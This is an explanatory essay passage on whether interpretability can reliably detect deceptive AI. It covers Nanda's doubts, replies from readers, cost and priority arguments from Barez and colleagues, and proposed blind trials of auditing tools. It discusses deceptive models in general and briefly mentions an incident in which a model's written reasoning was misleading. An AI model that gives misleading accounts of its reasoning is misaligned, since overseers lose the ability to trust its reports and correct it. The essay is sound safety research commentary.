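Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to share the view that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, because a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its thoughts. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he writes that he now thinks this reasoning holds behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability. Networks represent many concepts with the same neurons, the tools for separating them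 make errors, and nobody knows how to show that a search for deception missed nothing. By "highly reliable", Nanda means something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe, and he doesn't expect any current approach to achieve that for superintelligent systems.

One reader replied that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only the part they understood and leave out any deception hidden in the rest. Another objected that, as far as they knew, no explanation had yet accounted for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of a model it was meant to explain. Nanda added that researchers can miss a lot even in what they now say they understand, for instance in the exact strength of each feature, and that many rules that make sense separately might combine into something nobody expected. He thought a stricter kind of understanding might make the idea work, but doubted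 that anyone could achieve it.

Developers who built a model from parts they understood would avoid having to prove a negative, because they wouldn't be searching an existing model. But the new model might behave differently from the existing one, and it would need its own safety case.

Another reader argued that behavioural tests may look better in research than they would in practice, because companies train their products hard to seem friendly and researchers rarely put as much effort into their test models. Evidence from a model's internals may therefore be more valuable in practice, relative to behavioural tests, than research suggests. Nanda agreed in principle. The Mythos 5 incident gives the argument some support because the model's written reasoning was misleading, though readings of its internals did not settle the matter either.

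Amodei and Nanda disagree less about current tools than the titles of their essays suggest. A test that caught 95% of faults would meet Amodei's goal but fall well short of Nanda's standard. Nanda still wants developers to include interpretability among their safeguards, because its mistakes may differ from those of behavioural tests. His pessimism doesn't extend to discoveries by large numbers of AI researchers, which he doesn't feel able to predict. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that he no longer thought interpretability could guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, but that he didn't think anything else could either.

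*AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* estimates a less than 20% chance that developers will manage a highly convincing safety case by any method if, within four years, companies build AI that outperforms top human experts.

The more pressing question is how to divide limited time and money. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains that his team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards work it can test on today's models. One reason was Anthropic's research on test awareness, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods. Leo Gao argues instead for complete understanding. Both could be right, since a developer preparing a safety case this year and a researcher planning for the next decade need different things.

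Barez and colleagues note that training a cross-layer transcoder for a nine-billion-weight model can take thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips, and that money spent on interpretability might otherwise fund behavioural safeguards that reduce risk sooner. They warn that requiring complete understanding before release could delay useful products and the experience gained from using them. They would generally let developers release models that meet well-defined practical thresholds, with exceptions for high-stakes uses.

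They also recommend behavioural tests, probes and automated auditors for auditing a model before release, and list neither circuits nor maps for that task. They suggest circuits for monitoring a model in use and for checking whether its stated reasoning is genuine. For shaping what a model learns in training, they suggest studies of how it develops. These recommendations fit the evidence well, since circuits are better for testing a specific suspicion than for finding one, and the most convincing experiments with maps have changed what a network learned.

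Some argue that funders should estimate how much safety interpretability would add, compared with other uses of the money, before investing heavily in it. Nobody can yet make that estimate for maps or circuits. Blind trials comparing the same auditors with and without each tool would provide the missing figures, and would cost far less than mapping a frontier model and then finding that the map made no difference.
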